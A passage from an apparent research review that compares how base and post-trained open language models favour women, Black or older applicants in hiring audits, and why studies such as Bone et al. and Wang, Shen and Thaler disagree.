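| Model | Gap before | Gap after | Use of skills before | Use of skills after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | +3 | 0 | 1.71 | 1.97 |
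| Falcon H1 | +6 | +5 | 1.92 | 3.13 |
| Gemma 3 | +1 | +4 | 0.30 | 3.29 |
| GLM 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.22 | 3.01 |
| Granite 4 | 0 | +4 | 0.03 | 2.83 |
| Ministral 3 | +2 | +2 | 0.59 | 2.55 |
| Moonlight | +1 | +1 | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| Nemotron Nano 3 | +3.3 | +9.8 | 0.20 | 1.79 |
| Olmo 3 | +2.6 | +2.4 | 1.30 | 2.37 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0 | +2 | 2.23 | 2.96 |

The gap rose in four models, fell in three and stayed the same in three, based on the rounded coefficients. Olmo 3's decrease was only 0.2 points, well within the margin of error. Nemotron Nano 3 accounts for more than half of the average increase. Without it, the average increase is 0.5 points, which is still statistically significant.

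That significance applies only to these ten models. The standard error accounts for variation across vacancies and profiles, but not across models, which changed by very different amounts. If the ten are treated as a sample of open models, the average increase of 1.1 points has a margin of error of about 2 points, so it could easily be zero for open models in general. The base models' preference for women is more certain, at about 1.9 points with a margin of 1.4.

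Post-training had a larger and more consistent effect on age, with the average penalty for older applicants growing from 2.1 to 5.7 points.

Bone and colleagues repeated the experiment with a prompt that showed one applicant at a time and asked for a rating from 1 to 10. They describe the results as qualitatively similar but give a number only for the change in the age penalty (0.075 points), and they show the gender results in a chart without numbers. The size of the gender shift is therefore well documented only for the choice between two applicants.

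### Black and White applicants

The averages hide a difference between Black and White applicants. The appendix gives coefficients for each combination of race, gender and age, from which the gender gap within each race follows:

| Average of ten models | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| White women minus White men | +3.1 | +3.3 |
| Black women minus Black men | +0.9 | +2.9 |

Almost all of the increase came from Black applicants. Among White applicants, post-training left the average preference for women nearly unchanged.

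Granite 4 is the most extreme case. Among younger applicants, its base version favoured White women over White men by 5 points and penalised Black women relative to Black men by about 5 points, so the average gap was zero. After post-training, the model favoured women of both races by 4 points. In this case, post-training did replace a penalty for women with a preference, but only for Black women.

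How common the names are may explain the pattern in the base models. A base model forced to write one of two names might favor the more common one, and several of the Black women's names on the list, such as Lakesha and Tomeka, are probably rare in its training text. Bone and colleagues did not test this. They argue that particular names are unlikely to have distorted the results because each group has about 500 full names, but these combine only 19 first names with 26 surnames. Men and women of the same race share the surnames, so the gender comparison depends on 38 women's and 38 men's first names.

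### Olmo 3 at each stage

The Allen Institute for AI publishes versions of Olmo 3 from several stages of its post-training, so researchers can track the gap from one stage to the next. In the last stage, after instruction tuning and preference training, the model is trained on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

| Stage | Gender gap | Use of skills |
|---|---|---|
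| Base model | +2.6 | 1.30 |
| After instruction tuning | +2.6 | 1.94 |
| After preference training | +2.3 | 2.27 |
| After training on checkable tasks | +2.4 | 2.37 |

The gap has a standard error of 0.3 to 0.4 points at every stage, so these differences are all within the noise. Post-training did change Olmo's choices in other ways. It nearly doubled the model's use of skills, and instruction tuning alone doubled the penalty for older applicants. The preference for women came from pretraining and persisted through post-training.

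Olmo 3 7B, a smaller model in the same family, gave a different result on a different task. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked it to write stories about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't specify the worker's gender. Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.3 times as high after instruction tuning, 2.8 times after preference training and 3.1 times after the last stage. The base model already made more characters women than American employment figures would suggest, except in heavily male-dominated jobs.

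The instruction data do not obviously explain the increase. Gadhia and colleagues found only 7.7% more female than male words in them, and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly in connection with men. The prompts could account for part of it, since the base model received a first-person opening to continue and the later versions received an instruction. In any case, the hiring results show that a model can become much more likely to portray a worker as a woman without its family showing a greater tendency to choose women for interviews.

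### How guessing hides a preference

Suppose a model compares the applicants in only 20% of trials and guesses in the rest, and favours women by 5 points when it compares. Its measured gap will be 0.2 × 5 = 1 point. If post-training raises the share of comparisons to 90%, the measured gap rises to 4.5 points. Post-training would only have made the model guess less often, but an auditor would conclude that it had more than quadrupled the preference for women.

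Bone and colleagues ran so many trials that random choices mostly average out, which leaves a gap that is too small. The early models that Iso and colleagues tested had the opposite problem, because their erratic scores could produce a gap by chance.

Guessing also shrinks the effect of skills, and by the same proportion, so the skills coefficients indicate which base models guessed most. Five of them (Granite, Moonlight, Nemotron, Gemma and Ministral) barely used skills, with coefficients of 0.59 or less. The other five had coefficients of at least 1.30. The average gender gaps of the two groups changed in different ways:

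| Base version | Gap before | Gap after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely used skills | +1.5 | +4.2 | +2.7 |
| Used skills | +2.3 | +1.9 | -0.4 |

The whole average increase came from models that had mostly been guessing before post-training. Among those that could already tell the applicants apart, post-training did not strengthen the preference for women. This contrast could be due to chance, since each group has only five models and the first includes Nemotron, but it is consistent with post-training mainly exposing an existing preference.

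The average coefficients also suggest that gender mattered less relative to skills after post-training. The effect of skills grew to 2.3 times its original size, while the gender gap grew to about 1.6 times. In Olmo 3, gender's weight relative to skills roughly halved.

Guessing could also hide a penalty. Granite's base model used skills so little that its average gap of zero is almost no evidence of what it would do if it compared the applicants properly. But guessing can only shrink a gap, not reverse it, so the positive gaps in the base versions of Nemotron and Ministral don't hide penalties. The best evidence that there was no general penalty for post-training to remove is that none of the five base models that did use skills penalised women.

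### A second study with ten matched pairs

Wang, Shen and Thaler made the same kind of comparison in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) but reached a different conclusion. They found that post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, and they attribute the preference mainly to post-training.

The study tested ten matched pairs of Llama, Qwen and Olmo models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. For each of 177 occupations, it generated 100 resumes from public labour-market data and drew 400 pairs of candidates with different qualifications. A block near the top of each resume stated the candidate's gender and race, and whether they reported a disability. The model chose between the two candidates, shown in random order, by answering "1" or "2". Each model made 70,800 choices in total.

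The researchers measured how much each characteristic changed the log-odds of selection:

| Difference between candidates | Base | Post-trained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman instead of man | 0.026 | 0.126 | 5.0 |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 4.5 |
| One more year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 4.3 |
| Better general skills | 0.074 | 0.304 | 4.1 |
| Better grades | 0.142 | 0.496 | 3.5 |
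| Technology skills | 0.088 | 0.295 | 3.4 |

For two otherwise equal candidates, a coefficient of 0.026 corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 points, and one of 0.126 to about 3.2 points. The larger gap almost matches the +3.1 points that Bone and colleagues found after post-training. The two studies' results differ mainly for the base models, which had a gap of only 0.6 points in this study and 2.0 points in Bone and colleagues'.

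Much of the 396% increase in the gender effect probably arose because the models guessed less after post-training. The base models hardly responded to qualifications, and the candidates' characteristics were essentially useless for predicting the models' choices. After post-training, the effect of every qualification grew to between 3.4 and 4.5 times its original size. The effect of gender grew to 5.0 times, but the base effect is so small that, given its margin of error, the true multiple could be anywhere from about 3.7 to 7.5. The study excluded one base model, Qwen 2.5 3B, because it needed too many retries to produce valid answers.

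The results by occupation are harder to explain in this way. The researchers allowed the gender gap to vary with women's share of the workforce. Converted to points for evenly matched candidates in jobs with average pay and employment, their estimates are:

| | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Most male-dominated occupation | 0 | +2.7 |
| Most female-dominated occupation | +1.3 | +3.7 |

Women gained roughly the same amount in both kinds of job. If the models had only stopped guessing, a gap of 0 would have stayed near 0 and a gap of +1.3 would have grown to about +5. Given the standard errors, chance is an unlikely but possible explanation for the similar gains. Post-training therefore seems to have added a general preference for women in these models to the pattern by occupation that the base models had already learned.

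Post-training also made the preference for women larger in better-paid occupations, which the base models had not clearly shown.

### Why the two studies may differ

One possible reason the results disagree is that the studies signaled gender differently. Wang, Shen and Thaler stated it outright, alongside race and disability, while Bone and colleagues used names. Post-training may teach models to respond more to an explicit label than to a name. GPT 5.4's salary recommendations in *Automating inequality?* also depended on how gender was signaled.

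Olmo 3 32B would be a good model for investigating the difference because both teams tested it. Its gender gap did not change in Bone and colleagues' study. Wang, Shen and Thaler changed the first candidate's label from male to female and used the model's internal activations to measure how far this pushed it towards answering "1". The push in women's favour was stronger after post-training. Giving both versions of the model the same pairs of resumes, once with labels and once with names only, would show whether the way gender is indicated explains the difference.

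All 20 post-trained models in the study favoured women, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. These are the two models that clearly favoured men when Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi gave them Indian job advertisements without resumes, so their preference for men evidently depended on that task or setting.

### Evidence that biases start in pretraining

Before either comparison, Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024) suggested in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* that alignment caused a similar pattern. They gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B lists of eight names, one man's and one woman's from each of four racial groups, and asked them to pick the best candidate for a job. GPT-3.5 chose white women's names most often in 28 of 40 occupations, and Llama 3 did so in 26. Yet the models usually recommended slightly lower salaries for women than for men with identical biographies, by up to 1.8%.

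Nghiem and colleagues guessed that alignment might explain why women did well in the hiring task but badly in the salary task. They tested only post-trained models. Bone and colleagues' results make it less likely that alignment fully explains the hiring preference, but they did not study salaries, so the contrast between hiring and pay remains unexplained.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning more directly, though for a different kind of bias. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, three times per combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as judging an option differently when it is worded as a gain instead of a loss. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction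 data, which suggests that pretraining shaped these biases more than the instruction data did.

The resemblance was modest. On a scale from -1 to 1 for how well the models fall into separate groups, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03. Similar tests on versions of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B also suggested that the base model was the main influence.

One of the biases shows that a base model can have a tendency its scores don't reveal. People are more likely to judge a logical argument valid if they find its conclusion believable. On one version of this test, both base models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and -0.03 for T5). After their original fine-tuning, the scores were -0.32 and +0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most of the models kept the direction associated with their base model. A near-zero score before fine-tuning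 therefore doesn't prove that fine-tuning created the bias seen afterwards. The same caution applies to the hiring gap in Granite's base model.

Their work also gives reason to doubt results from a single fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning involves chance, for example in the order of the training examples. When the researchers approximately repeated the original fine-tuning, the new models' average bias scores correlated only moderately with the originals', at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Some of that difference comes from a training method that used less compute and, for T5, a smaller dataset. But Bone and colleagues had just one post-trained version of each model, so a change of a few points in Ernie or Gemma might not recur if the developer trained the model again.

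### Stereotypes that remain after alignment

A model that prefers women in hiring can still show gender stereotypes. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight aligned models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family. GPT-4 did well on standard bias tests and, in earlier research, mostly refused to agree with statements such as that women are bad at managing people. But when asked to pair words with men's or women's names, all eight models linked science more with men. They also tended to link women with the home and the humanities.

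The associations also affected decisions. GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, who were to lead one workshop on weddings and one on management. It tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop and Ben the management one. This task tests how a model divides roles between two people, while a screening audit tests whether it selects a woman or a man with the same record for an interview. A model can slightly favor women for every job and still assign men to management when it has to divide the roles.

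Bai and colleagues did not test any base models, so their results can't show how alignment affected the associations. Two other studies compared models before and after fine-tuning, but neither tested hiring. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) measured how much expertise models conveyed when a prompt described a person's demographic group and occupation, and found that instruction tuning generally raised the scores but left the order of the groups largely the same. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found that alignment increased implicit bias in word-association tasks, but they studied race rather than gender.

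### How untouched the base models were

The comparison assumes that a base model shows the effects of pretraining alone, which may no longer be true. Many developers now end pretraining with a stage called mid-training. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models, describes this stage as further training on a smaller amount of higher-quality text, often about mathematics or code. If this text includes questions with answers, the base model has already had something close to instruction tuning.

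Chatbot writing can also reach base models through ordinary web text, which now contains a great deal of it. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule out that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on other models' output, and it treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as comparatively free of such output. Chatbots of 2023 and 2024 mostly favoured women in hiring tests, so a base model trained on their output might have picked up the same preference. In that case, the base models' gap of 2.0 points would partly result from earlier post-training by other companies.

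There is no direct evidence that this happened to the ten models. Checking would require repeating the test on base models from before late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Bone and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or later, and the oldest in Wang, Shen and Thaler's study date from 2024. Neither study can rule out that older base models penalised women and that the post-training of that time removed the penalty. Older base models would probably also guess more, so a fair test would have to measure their use of skills as well.

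### Closed models

Outside researchers can't compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial models before and after fine-tuning, because the companies don't release the base versions or the fine-tuning data. Wang, Shen and Thaler tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 and found that they favoured women, but had to leave them out of the matched comparison. Researchers can measure how GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini differ, but can't tell whether the difference arose in pretraining, instruction tuning or preference training.

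The ten open models in Bone and colleagues' study are an imperfect substitute for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. They are recent and fairly small, and their developers may have learned from the same public datasets and from each other. But the study shows that a preference for women can exist before post-training, so it isn't safe to assume that post-training created the preference in GPT-4o-mini or Claude 3 Haiku.

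The companies could settle the question for their own models with little effort. Bone and colleagues have published their prompts, and their final evaluation of all 20 model versions took about 24 hours on one chip.
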